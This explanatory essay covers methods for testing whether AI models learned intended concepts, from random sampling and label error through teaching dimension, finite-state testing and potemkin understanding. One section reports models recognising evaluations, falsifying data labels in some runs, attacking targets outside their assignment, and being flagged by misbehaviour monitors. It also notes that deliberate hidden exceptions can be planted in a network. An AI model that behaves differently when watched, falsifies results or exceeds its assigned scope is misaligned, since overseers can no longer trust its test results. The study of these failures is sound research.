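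Correct labels are just as important, because the test compares the model with the labels, not with the intended concept. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, 3,000 tests without a disagreement limit the model's disagreement with the intended concept to about 1.1 per cent. More tests would lower only the 0.1 that comes from sampling. A perfect score would probably mean that the model had learned the labellers' mistakes, since a model that followed the intended concept exactly would disagree with about 30 of the 3,000 labels. Some methods avoid labels by estimating error from how often separately trained models disagree, though models can share a mistake, as the CoinRun agents did.

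### Models that can tell they are being tested

Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests and in use. A model that gave the intended answers only when the input looked like a test would pass any number of random tests. Its rule would resemble Goodman's grue. Unlike an emerald, though, a language model may respond differently when examined, because its input may reveal that it is being tested. Ruling this out requires an assumption about what the model could have learned, which random sampling seemed to make unnecessary.

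Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. One measure of it is how often the possibility of a test comes up in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found such mentions in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6 per cent.

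In one of Apollo's tasks, a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The 3/n rule puts the rate on that version of the task below 0.015 per cent. But Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Another 20,000 runs of the same task would have lowered the limit without addressing that objection.

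A more realistic test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept the preceding conversations, and had Astra produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns, and 73 from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged none for the most serious category, behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. For Astra, this puts the rate of flags in that category below about one in 18,000, if the tasks are treated as independent draws. This bound covers only employees' coding tasks and behaviour that the monitor can detect.

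Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these simulations, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer of the serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that Astra didn't do better only because it recognised the simulation, but leaving out those tasks can't account for awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

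Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being evaluated in six models with public weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to distinguish real users' conversations from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random conversation and a random test question in the right order more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But another AI system that read the models' answers to the honesty test found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them.

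Counting the answers that mention a test may therefore understate how often models can detect one. The evidence is suggestive at best, because users' conversations and honesty questions also differ in subject and style, and the probe could be detecting those differences instead. The probe's scores also barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly inferred that the targets aren't real, the test overstates the danger. The institute did not yet know how much this possibility influenced Astra's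 actions.

### The case for getting every answer right

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose systems should aim for more than a low error rate. Statistical learning aims for few errors on average under some distribution, while *exact learning* aims for full agreement, meaning the right answer on every possible input. They reason that developers don't know which distribution the inputs will come from, so the system has to do well under all of them. Since a distribution can put all its weight on one input, doing well under every distribution means doing well on every input.

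Zhang and colleagues trained models on simple logic problems, each of which lists some facts and some if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows. They used two problem generators. Each could in principle produce any problem in the space, and both gave a similar mix of yes and no answers. Models trained on problems from one generator were perfect on new problems from it but did no better than chance on problems from the other. A test of 3,000 problems from the first generator with no errors would have supported an estimate that the error rate was below 0.1 per cent. That estimate would have been correct for the first generator, but the error rate on the second was about 50 per cent.

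György and colleagues repeated the experiment with another type of network, and also tried training it to write out each step of the deduction. With that training, its accuracy was 1.0 on the familiar generator and 0.999, which is still not exact, on the other. So the collapse isn't inevitable, and teaching a model the procedure can help a great deal.

Their mathematical argument is more general. For example, one rule for comparing two whole numbers returns yes if the first is larger, and another returns yes if the first is at least as large. Their results differ only when the numbers are equal. If each number has m binary digits and all pairs are equally likely, the probability of an equal pair is 1/2^m. For 32-digit binary numbers, this is about one in 4.3 billion, so a tester would need about 13 billion random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of drawing an equal one, but only one test if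 they chose an equal pair such as 7 and 7.

György and colleagues show that a common kind of network has no training bias towards the right rule here. The two rules are equally simple, and swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns one into the other. A training procedure that treats yes and no alike, and all input positions alike, therefore favours neither rule until the training data include an equal pair.

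This makes a good case that random samples can't establish exactness on large input spaces, but whether developers need exactness is a separate question. György and colleagues consider the objection that training on more and more benchmarks may remove mistakes until systems are reliable for all practical purposes. They reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable when the result could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to want exactness in high-stakes systems, but a weaker one for a spam filter. Many of their examples of faulty reasoning come from models that are now old, and they grant that newer models often don't have the reported problems, but the argument about equal numbers doesn't depend on those examples.

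Exactness is also hard to check. They note that a tester might have to try all 2^(2m) pairs in the comparison problem unless someone can prove the network correct, but they argue that a goal can be worth pursuing even when nobody can fully verify success. Exact learning also requires every input to have a right answer. They therefore restrict their proposal to well-specified reasoning problems, and accept that the goal can't be met in general for tasks such as image recognition, where only examples define the right answer. Exact learning is a reasonable goal for addition but not for the concept "pedestrian", because some inputs have no settled answer.

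### Agreement beyond chance

A high rate of agreement can also mislead a tester who compares a model with people. Suppose two systems each get 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. Accuracy alone produces this much agreement, so the two systems may work in completely different ways.

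Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the expected agreement is 0.82, so κ is 0 if the systems agree on 82 per cent of questions and 0.5 if they agree on 91 per cent. Researchers call κ *error consistency* when they use it to measure whether two systems get the same items right and wrong. It is informative only if there are errors to compare, because the formula gives zero divided by zero for two systems with perfect scores.

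*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used error consistency to compare 45 vision models with people, with a focus on Gestalt grouping, the way human vision organises parts into wholes. In one task, the models named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories, as ten people had already done. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those matched the error consistency among the people, a κ of 0.489, and the other thirty had a median of 78 per cent of that value.

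The sample is small, and the people differed a lot (κ between pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812), so the exact ranking of the models deserves little weight. The study still gives good reason not to infer from a model's accuracy that it recognizes shapes the way people do. A high κ wouldn't establish that either, because some silhouettes may be hard whatever rule a system uses.

Whether a low κ counts against a model depends on the intended concept. If the developers want the model to name the object that is really there, it doesn't need to repeat people's mistakes. But Athreya and Malladi consider models that screen chart designs for human readers, and such a model should misread a chart when those readers would.

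## Test sets that single out one concept

Agreement on random tests limits how often a model's concept differs from the intended one, but it seldom shows that the two are the same. A tester who chooses the inputs can sometimes prove that they are the same with very few tests. This requires a list of the concepts the model could have learned, and tests that rule out all of them except the intended one.

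### Choosing tests to rule out rivals

In the earlier example of the eight balls and blocks, the intended concept is "round". If the model can only have learned a rule of the form "has all the attributes in S", where S is some selection from round, red and large, there are eight possible rules. S might contain only "round", or both "red" and "large". If S is empty, the rule accepts everything.

The tester first shows a small blue ball, and the model answers yes. This excludes every rule that requires red or large, which leaves "round" and the rule that accepts everything. The tester then shows a large red block, and the model answers no. Only "round" is left, so the model will also be right about the six objects it hasn't seen.

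Here two tests prove full agreement. An *identifying test set* is a set of inputs on which only one candidate gives all the right answers.

The proof depends on which concepts the model could have learned. Suppose the candidates were instead all the rules about a single attribute: "round", "red", "large" and their opposites. The same two answers would fit "round", "blue" and "small". Replacing the large red block with a large red ball would leave only "round", because "blue" and "small" both give no for that ball. But the new pair wouldn't have worked for the first list, since the rule that accepts everything also gives yes for both objects. If the model could have learned any of the 256 concepts, either pair would leave 64 of them.

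### How many tests it takes

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied a teacher who picks labelled examples so that any learner whose guess fits them all must have the right concept. A tester has the same problem, with the model in the learner's place. For each concept in a candidate set C, find the size of the smallest test set that identifies it. The *teaching dimension* of C is the largest of these sizes:

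TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest test set that identifies c)

Suppose a rule has the form "has all the attributes in S", where S contains r attributes. The tester first shows an object that has the attributes in S and no others. If the model accepts it, the learned rule requires nothing outside S. The tester then shows r more objects, each lacking a different attribute in S, and each rejection proves that the missing attribute is required. This takes r + 1 tests, or r if S contains every attribute, because the first test is then unnecessary. With 100 attributes, there are 2^100 possible objects and just as many rules, but the rule "round" takes only two tests and no rule takes more than 100.

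Rules about ranges are nearly as easy to identify. Suppose a machine accepts a part if each of ten measurements, all whole numbers from 0 to 99, lies within its own range. There are 10^20 possible parts. Goldman and Kearns show that two tests at opposite corners of the accepted region, plus one just beyond each upper and lower limit, identify the rule. That makes at most 22 tests.

Their hardest example looks simpler than either of these. The candidates are a rule that accepts everything and, for each object, a rule that accepts everything except that object. With eight objects, there are nine candidates, and the tester has to show all eight objects to confirm that the model accepts everything, because any object left out might be the exception. Each of the other rules can be identified with a single test, in which the tester shows the exception and the model rejects it. Removing the rule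 that accepts everything would leave only these easier cases, but it would also remove the rule the tester wanted to confirm.

The same difficulty arises with any intended concept. If the candidates are "round" and the eight rules that each differ from it on one object, confirming "round" again takes all eight tests. Identification takes many tests when the rivals agree with the intended concept almost everywhere, so the length of the candidate list is a poor guide to the number of tests. With 100 attributes, the first list had about 10^30 rules and needed at most 100 tests, while a list with only one more rule than there are objects can require testing every object.

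Limiting the candidates to short rules does not always remove such rivals. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) studied formulas that combine attributes using only "and" and "or", and whose length grows polynomially with the number of attributes. He proved that their teaching dimension grows exponentially. This result concerns the worst concept in the class, and a typical one may need far fewer tests. Still, even if we could establish that training tends to produce simple rules, that wouldn't guarantee that a small test set could identify the concept.

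Finding the smallest set of tests that together exclude every rival can be hard too. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the minimum cover problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. A tester can instead keep choosing the input that excludes the most remaining rivals, which gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Either way, the tester must be able to identify the rivals.

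### Machines that remember

All these rules judge one object at a time. Many systems also respond to earlier inputs, so a tester has to consider sequences of inputs, and there are infinitely many of those even if the system accepts only two kinds of input. The usual mathematical model is a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a finite number of states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

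A hypothetical sorter on a conveyor belt sends balls alternately left and right, starting with left. Blocks go straight on and don't affect the order. The sorter needs two states, "next ball left" and "next ball right", and it starts in the first.

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine if nothing limits what the machine could be. For any number of balls the tester sends through, another machine with enough states to count them could behave perfectly until the test is over and then send every later ball to the left.

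*Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) bounds the size of the smallest wrong machine that passes a test suite. Let L be the length of the shortest test that isn't the beginning of a longer test in the suite. If the correct machine has n states, then some wrong machine with at most (L + 1) · n states passes every test. The paper's example is a two-state machine with the tests 0000 and 100, which exclude every wrong machine with up to two states. Here L is 3, so some wrong machine with at most eight states must pass, and the paper constructs one with four.

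### The W-method

If the number of states has a known limit, finitely many tests are enough. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to construct them using what engineers now call the W-method. He wanted to check a design with n states against a correct version that nobody had written down, assuming that the correct version had at most m states. His theorem applies to any comparison of a known machine with an unknown one, so the known machine can also be the intended one and the unknown machine the system under test. Both machines must accept the same inputs and start each test from a fixed initial state, every state must be reachable, and no two states of the same machine may behave identically.

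The recipe uses two sets of input sequences. The first, P, brings the machine into each of its states and then tries each input there. For the sorter, P contains the empty sequence, "ball", "block", "ball, ball" and "ball, block". The second set, W, tells the states apart by their outputs. For the sorter, W needs only the sequence "ball", because the sorter sends a ball left in one state and right in the other.

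If m = n, the tests are the members of P, each followed by a member of W. After dropping those that are only the beginnings of others, three remain:

| Test | Correct output |
|---|---|
| block, ball | straight on, left |
| ball, ball, ball | left, right, left |
| ball, block, ball | left, straight on, right |

Any machine with at most two states that passes these three tests will sort every sequence correctly, however long.

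The final ball in each test shows which state the machine has reached. A test that tries each input once in each state, such as "block, ball, block, ball", can miss a mistake. A sorter that sends the first ball left and every later ball right gives four correct outputs on that sequence, even though the second ball doesn't return it to its first state as it should. The test with three balls in a row catches this.

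For m greater than n, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs between the two parts. If X is the set of inputs, W is replaced by

Z = W ∪ X·W ∪ … ∪ X^(m−n)·W

where X·W means any one input followed by a member of W. These insertions are necessary. A three-state sorter that sends the first ball left, the second right and all later balls left passes the three tests above. Allowing for a third state gives six tests, including four balls in a row, which this sorter fails.

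Because there are two kinds of input, each additional state allowed doubles the sorter's test suite, which has 3 · 2^(m−2) tests for a limit of m states. A limit of 12 states requires 3,072 tests, a limit of 22 about three million, and a limit of 102 about 4 × 10^30. With k kinds of input, the total length of the tests can grow in proportion to k^(m−n+1) · n³, according to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016). That is manageable for a large machine with few possible extra states, but not for a small machine with many.

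The method can be practical when the limit is tight. Chow worked through three real designs with pencil and paper. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, and these exposed a subtle error that trying every transition could have missed. A telephone-switching module, which he had first reduced to 11 states and five inputs, needed 135 tests.

In all three cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had the same number of states as the design. He says the limit on the number of states has to come from human judgement. The tests can't confirm it, because a machine with more states than the limit may pass them all. An engineer who has seen the program may have good grounds for guessing the limit, much better than those of someone who sees only the outputs.

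Later work has looked for assumptions that are easier to defend. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) replaces the limit on the number of states with a limit on how far any state lies from a chosen set of input sequences, which allows many more states. It proves that the W-method and several related methods still give complete test suites under this assumption, although another well-known method doesn't.

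Another extension matters for systems whose correct answers can vary in wording or by small amounts. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) requires the system's outputs only to be similar to the specified ones. The guarantee still holds if the states are *strongly separable*, which roughly means that some input sequence makes two states produce outputs so different that no output could count as similar to both. Without that condition, an incorrect system can pass, because an output halfway between two specified outputs may be acceptable for either state.

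### What a model treats as the same situation

The set W distinguishes states by what can follow them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, makes this the definition of a state, so two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are allowed after both. Two states may differ only in long continuations, so a test that looks just one step ahead can miss the difference.

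*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. Suppose the board is 1,000 rows high and a model always picks a column at random. It represents nothing about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. The paper also gives a pair of positions that share about 8.8 × 10^27 legal sequences of 29 moves.

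Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next steps are exactly right after every legal history has recovered the whole system of rules. But they stress that a model can be nearly right about the next step without having nearly recovered the rules, so they propose two tests based on longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations that are legal after one but not the other with those the model allows after one but not the other. Its recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

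The best-known application uses taxi journeys in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of directions, such as "east" and "north". They trained language models from scratch to predict the next direction on one of three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths ("noisy" routes), or random walks.

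By the usual standards the models did very well. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes for new pairs of start and end points were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. A probe could also recover the current intersection from the activations in more than 90 per cent of cases. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
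|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and none of the models was perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added others only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

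They also forced detours by randomly replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones. For the model trained on shortest routes, 99 per cent of journeys were valid without detours, 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, and 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. For the model trained on random walks, 97 per cent were valid even when the chance was 50 per cent.

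That robustness is a reason for some caution about the compression scores. When two routes lead to the same place, the pair counts as a failure if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The scores also depend on the probability a turn needs to count as allowed (1 per cent in the main results), although the researchers tried other settings. A score of 0.50 rules out the model having learned exactly the street map, but the model may still handle most journeys well.

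The compression failures also matter for the W-method. A model that treats two routes to the same state differently has, in effect, two states where the map has one. The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly but split about half of the sampled states this way. It therefore probably has more states than the true map, so setting m equal to n would have been wrong.

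Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same position, while one trained on artificial games did well. The two models had scored about equally on earlier tests. Older general language models also did badly at grouping equivalent descriptions in a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision, the share of equivalent pairs it treated as the same, was only 0.21.

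These tests are better at refuting a match than at proving one. A wrong continuation shows that the model's rule isn't the intended one, regardless of which other rules it could have learned. A perfect score would cover only the sampled pairs of histories, and concluding more from it would again require assuming a limit on the rules the model could have learned. The tests also require the true rules to be known and to fit a finite-state machine, so they suit street maps and board games but not a concept like "pedestrian".

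### Inferring the rule from the tests

Software engineers have another way to decide whether a test set is good enough. In 1983 Elaine Weyuker proposed that a test set is adequate if someone could correctly infer the program's general behaviour from the program's answers to those tests. Fraser and Walkinshaw turn this idea into a practical procedure in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*.

Fraser and Walkinshaw give the example of a program that sorts people into weight categories by body mass index. It should call an index below 25 "normal", but because of a bug the limit is 21. Five tests, with indices of about 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, reach every branch of the program and produce the right answers. They miss the bug because none of the indices is between 21 and 25. Fraser and Walkinshaw point out that nobody could work out from those five answers how height and weight determine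 the category, so the tests fail Weyuker's standard even though they cover the code.

Exact inference is usually infeasible, so their procedure approximates it. A learning program infers a model of the software from the software's answers to one test set, A, and then predicts its answers to a second set, B, from the same generator. If the program's error rate on B is below a chosen limit, A counts as approximately adequate. In their experiments, test sets produced with this standard in mind detected significantly more defects.

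This standard is less demanding than an identifying test set because it requires only that one learning program arrive at the right rule, not that the tests exclude every other rule. A learning program that prefers simple rules will infer "round" from the five answers that fit both "round" and "large ball", even if the model has learned "large ball". Set B will expose the mistake only if it contains a small ball.

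The second set therefore has the usual limits of a random sample, and both sets may miss the same rare cases. Because of this risk, Fraser and Walkinshaw also require the tests to execute all the code. This is sensible for ordinary software, where a special case often has its own branch. It works poorly for neural networks, because an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights on every input, so running them all reveals little about which cases the tests have covered.

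### Whether such a limit exists for a large network

As Peleska (2008) observes, hardware is finite, so every real system is a finite-state machine with a limited number of states, but the limit is far too large for a practical test of equivalence. For example, a language model that reads at most 1,000 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000 possible inputs of the full length alone. If each were a separate state, the W-method would have to allow for nearly all of them as extra states, and each extra state could multiply the number of tests by 100,000.

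Limiting the network's size doesn't solve the problem either. If a network sorts black-and-white pictures correctly and has one spare unit connected to every pixel and to the output, that unit's weights can be set so that it activates for only one picture and reverses the network's answer for it. There is such a network for every possible picture, and if all these networks are candidates, the tester has to try every picture, which is Goldman and Kearns's hardest case. For pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, that means 2^100 tests to exclude rivals that need only one more unit than the correct network.

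A usable limit on the candidate concepts would have to come from what training can produce rather than what the network could compute. For a large network, there seems to be no such limit that is both well supported and narrow enough to allow a complete test. Ordinary training may hardly ever produce a network with a single hidden exception, but correct answers on other inputs can't establish that. Someone could also add such an exception deliberately.

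## Why tests made for people can mislead about language models

A geometry exam can ask only a few dozen of the countless possible questions, yet we usually take a good result as evidence that the student understands geometry. Developers give language models many of the same exams and tend to interpret the scores the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If a model can misunderstand it in other ways, the same score is weaker evidence that the model understands the concept.

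### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. One well-chosen question exposes the mistake. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* S is a set of questions, none of them superfluous, such that

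if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A keystone set is an identifying test set whose candidates are the interpretations open to people, F_h. For a language model, the candidates are a separate set, F_l. Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h.

The argument requires only that F_l be included in F_h, not that the two be equal. If every interpretation open to models is also open to people, a model that passes the test must have the correct one. Equality matters only for the claim that no question is superfluous, because if models could make fewer kinds of mistake than people, some questions might not rule out any mistake a model could make.

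Inclusion isn't strictly necessary, because a test made for people can also rule out wrong concepts that only a model would learn. Suppose people learning "round" from the balls and blocks only ever confuse it with "red" or "large". A small blue ball is then a keystone set on its own, because only "round" gives yes. Suppose a model could also learn "bloll", the concept that covers large balls and small blocks. No person makes that mistake, but the small blue ball still rules it out. However, a model that has learned "blue" will pass and then accept blue blocks. For the exam to work, every wrong interpretation open to the model must fail at least one question, and examiners can check this only for the interpretations they have thought of.

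A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. Each input that such a model gets wrong is a *potemkin*. The model's score would still predict how it does on more questions from the same exam, but people mostly use language models for other things.

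### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used correct definitions as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct.

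The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, they produced an example that met extra conditions, such as a poem on a given theme containing a given word. In editing, they changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means chance-level performance. They did not scale the other two rates.

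| Task | Potemkin rate | Lowest and highest model | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28 per cent |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40 per cent |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40 per cent |

The models made the fewest mistakes on classification, although its doubled error rate in the first column makes it look like the hardest task. A LessWrong post titled *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling seems to inflate the numbers and makes the tables confusing. Doubling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but readers could take 0.55 to mean that models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they misclassified about 28%.

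In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme and, when asked, correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. A person would be very unlikely to give that combination of answers except through carelessness.

### Checking a model against its own answers

In the rhyme example, the model might have a slightly wrong but consistent interpretation of the concept, like the person who counts five, eight and five syllables, or it might have no consistent interpretation at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. Their *incoherence score* is twice the share of mismatches. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o,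 which contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases.

The same idea gives an automated way to look for potemkins on any subject. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If its answer is right, it writes five more questions that test the same concept and answers them. It then grades each answer without being told that the answer is its own. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that, which guards against a grader that approves everything. The score is the share of grades that differ from the expected ones, doubled as before. The average over nine models was 0.62, so about 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected.

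Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If the grader rejects an answer, either the answer or the grader was wrong, and in both cases the model has made a mistake about the concept. If the grader approves a wrong answer, the model has made two mistakes but the procedure counts none. The procedure therefore misses some failures but shouldn't count any that didn't happen.

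In the paper's illustration, Claude 3.5 answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to agree with this answer when grading it. The answer was correct, so the mistake was in the grading. The model contradicted itself, but someone who relied only on its answer would have been correctly informed.

The bound also assumes that every unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding of the concept. A model might instead have written an ambiguous question, or failed to put a real error into the version that was supposed to be wrong. Its instructions were to approve an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct too, so a minor slip in the working could also cause an unexpected grade. The two self-checks rank the models differently, so they evidently don't measure a single quality called understanding. Claude 3.5 had the second-highest incoherence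 score and the lowest potemkin rate in the automated procedure, while o3-mini was the most coherent but had a potemkin rate of 0.66.

### Objections to the benchmark

A definition is a weak keystone, because people can recite definitions they don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that we may not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student applies it. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Adding questions to the keystone helped only modestly.

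This is a fair reply, but ten more right answers is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of giving ten right answers in a row. The small improvement also fits the incoherence results, because past success predicts less when a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model instead followed one wrong rule, a few more questions would often expose it, and the models that passed would do much better afterwards.

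The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers set and graded the tasks. For game theory, a program checked the generated examples against exact conditions. One task asked for a table of nine outcomes in which a specified number were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but they may have understood some of the concepts and failed only to keep track of the exact conditions. In psychology, where experts graded the examples, no model's rate for generation was above 0.27. About 80 per cent of the graded edits came from game theory, so the overall rate of 0.40 for editing mostly reflects results from that field.

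In the classification task for psychological biases, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the majority in about 41 per cent of cases, but it got only 9 per cent of the game theory examples wrong. The model may be worse at psychology, or the labels may be more open to dispute. Some prompts were also odd. One asked for a single line of dialogue that would make it obvious that the writer of a long, angry post about her boyfriend was not being cynical about other people's motives.

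The largest gap is that nobody gave these tasks to people. Under the framework, a person who answers the keystone correctly can use the concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for tables of nine outcomes. Without human scores, we can't tell how many failures show a misunderstanding that people don't have, and how many show that a definition was never a keystone for people either.

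### Newer models and coloured grids

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to newer models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The usual score counts only whether the resulting grid is right.

The researchers asked five models to use each rule in five other ways: to write it as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 per cent of 400 puzzles in the ordinary way. The five models passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. Kimi K2.5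 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4 per cent, but passed all five tasks on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax M2.5, which had an ordinary score of 72.9 per cent.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tasks 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. But every model passed all five more often than its separate pass rates would predict if the tasks were independent, presumably because some puzzles are easier than others.

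A better test is whether trying new kinds of task finds more failures than repeating an old one. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, trying five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for trying a single task five times. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Many of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability rather than a gap between knowing a rule and using it. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten fresh versions of the tasks on 15 of those 20 puzzles.

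Beger, Yi and Mitchell also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When a program reproduced all of a puzzle's examples but the model got another task wrong, the program matched the wrong answer only 21.1 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as direct evidence of a failure like potemkin understanding. It shows that most of the mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a faulty program. But a program that is right in general can't match a wrong answer, so low agreement is largely to be expected. How often the models made such mistakes matters more than how often the programs matched them.

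The models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time on 50 new puzzles that they could not have seen in training. This result is striking, but the models mostly ran with little reasoning effort, and stronger ones have appeared since. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, and they did not measure how well people do on all five tasks. Some pairs that they labelled as breaking the rule may fit another rule that explains the examples equally well.

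### One concept in many forms

Another approach keeps the task the same and varies the examples of a concept. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) calls this *concept-based evaluation*. The tester picks a concept, such as sameness, and writes many problems that embody it in different ways. This deliberately breaks with the usual practice of taking test and training problems from the same source.

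The paper gives an extreme example of a source with a quirk that networks can exploit. RAVEN is a large set of computer-generated puzzles based on a human intelligence test. The solver picks the missing ninth figure of a grid from eight options. The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong option by changing an attribute of the right one, so the right answer had the most common shape, size and shade among the options. Networks that saw only the options could score over 90 per cent. People averaged 84 per cent, presumably by solving the puzzles.

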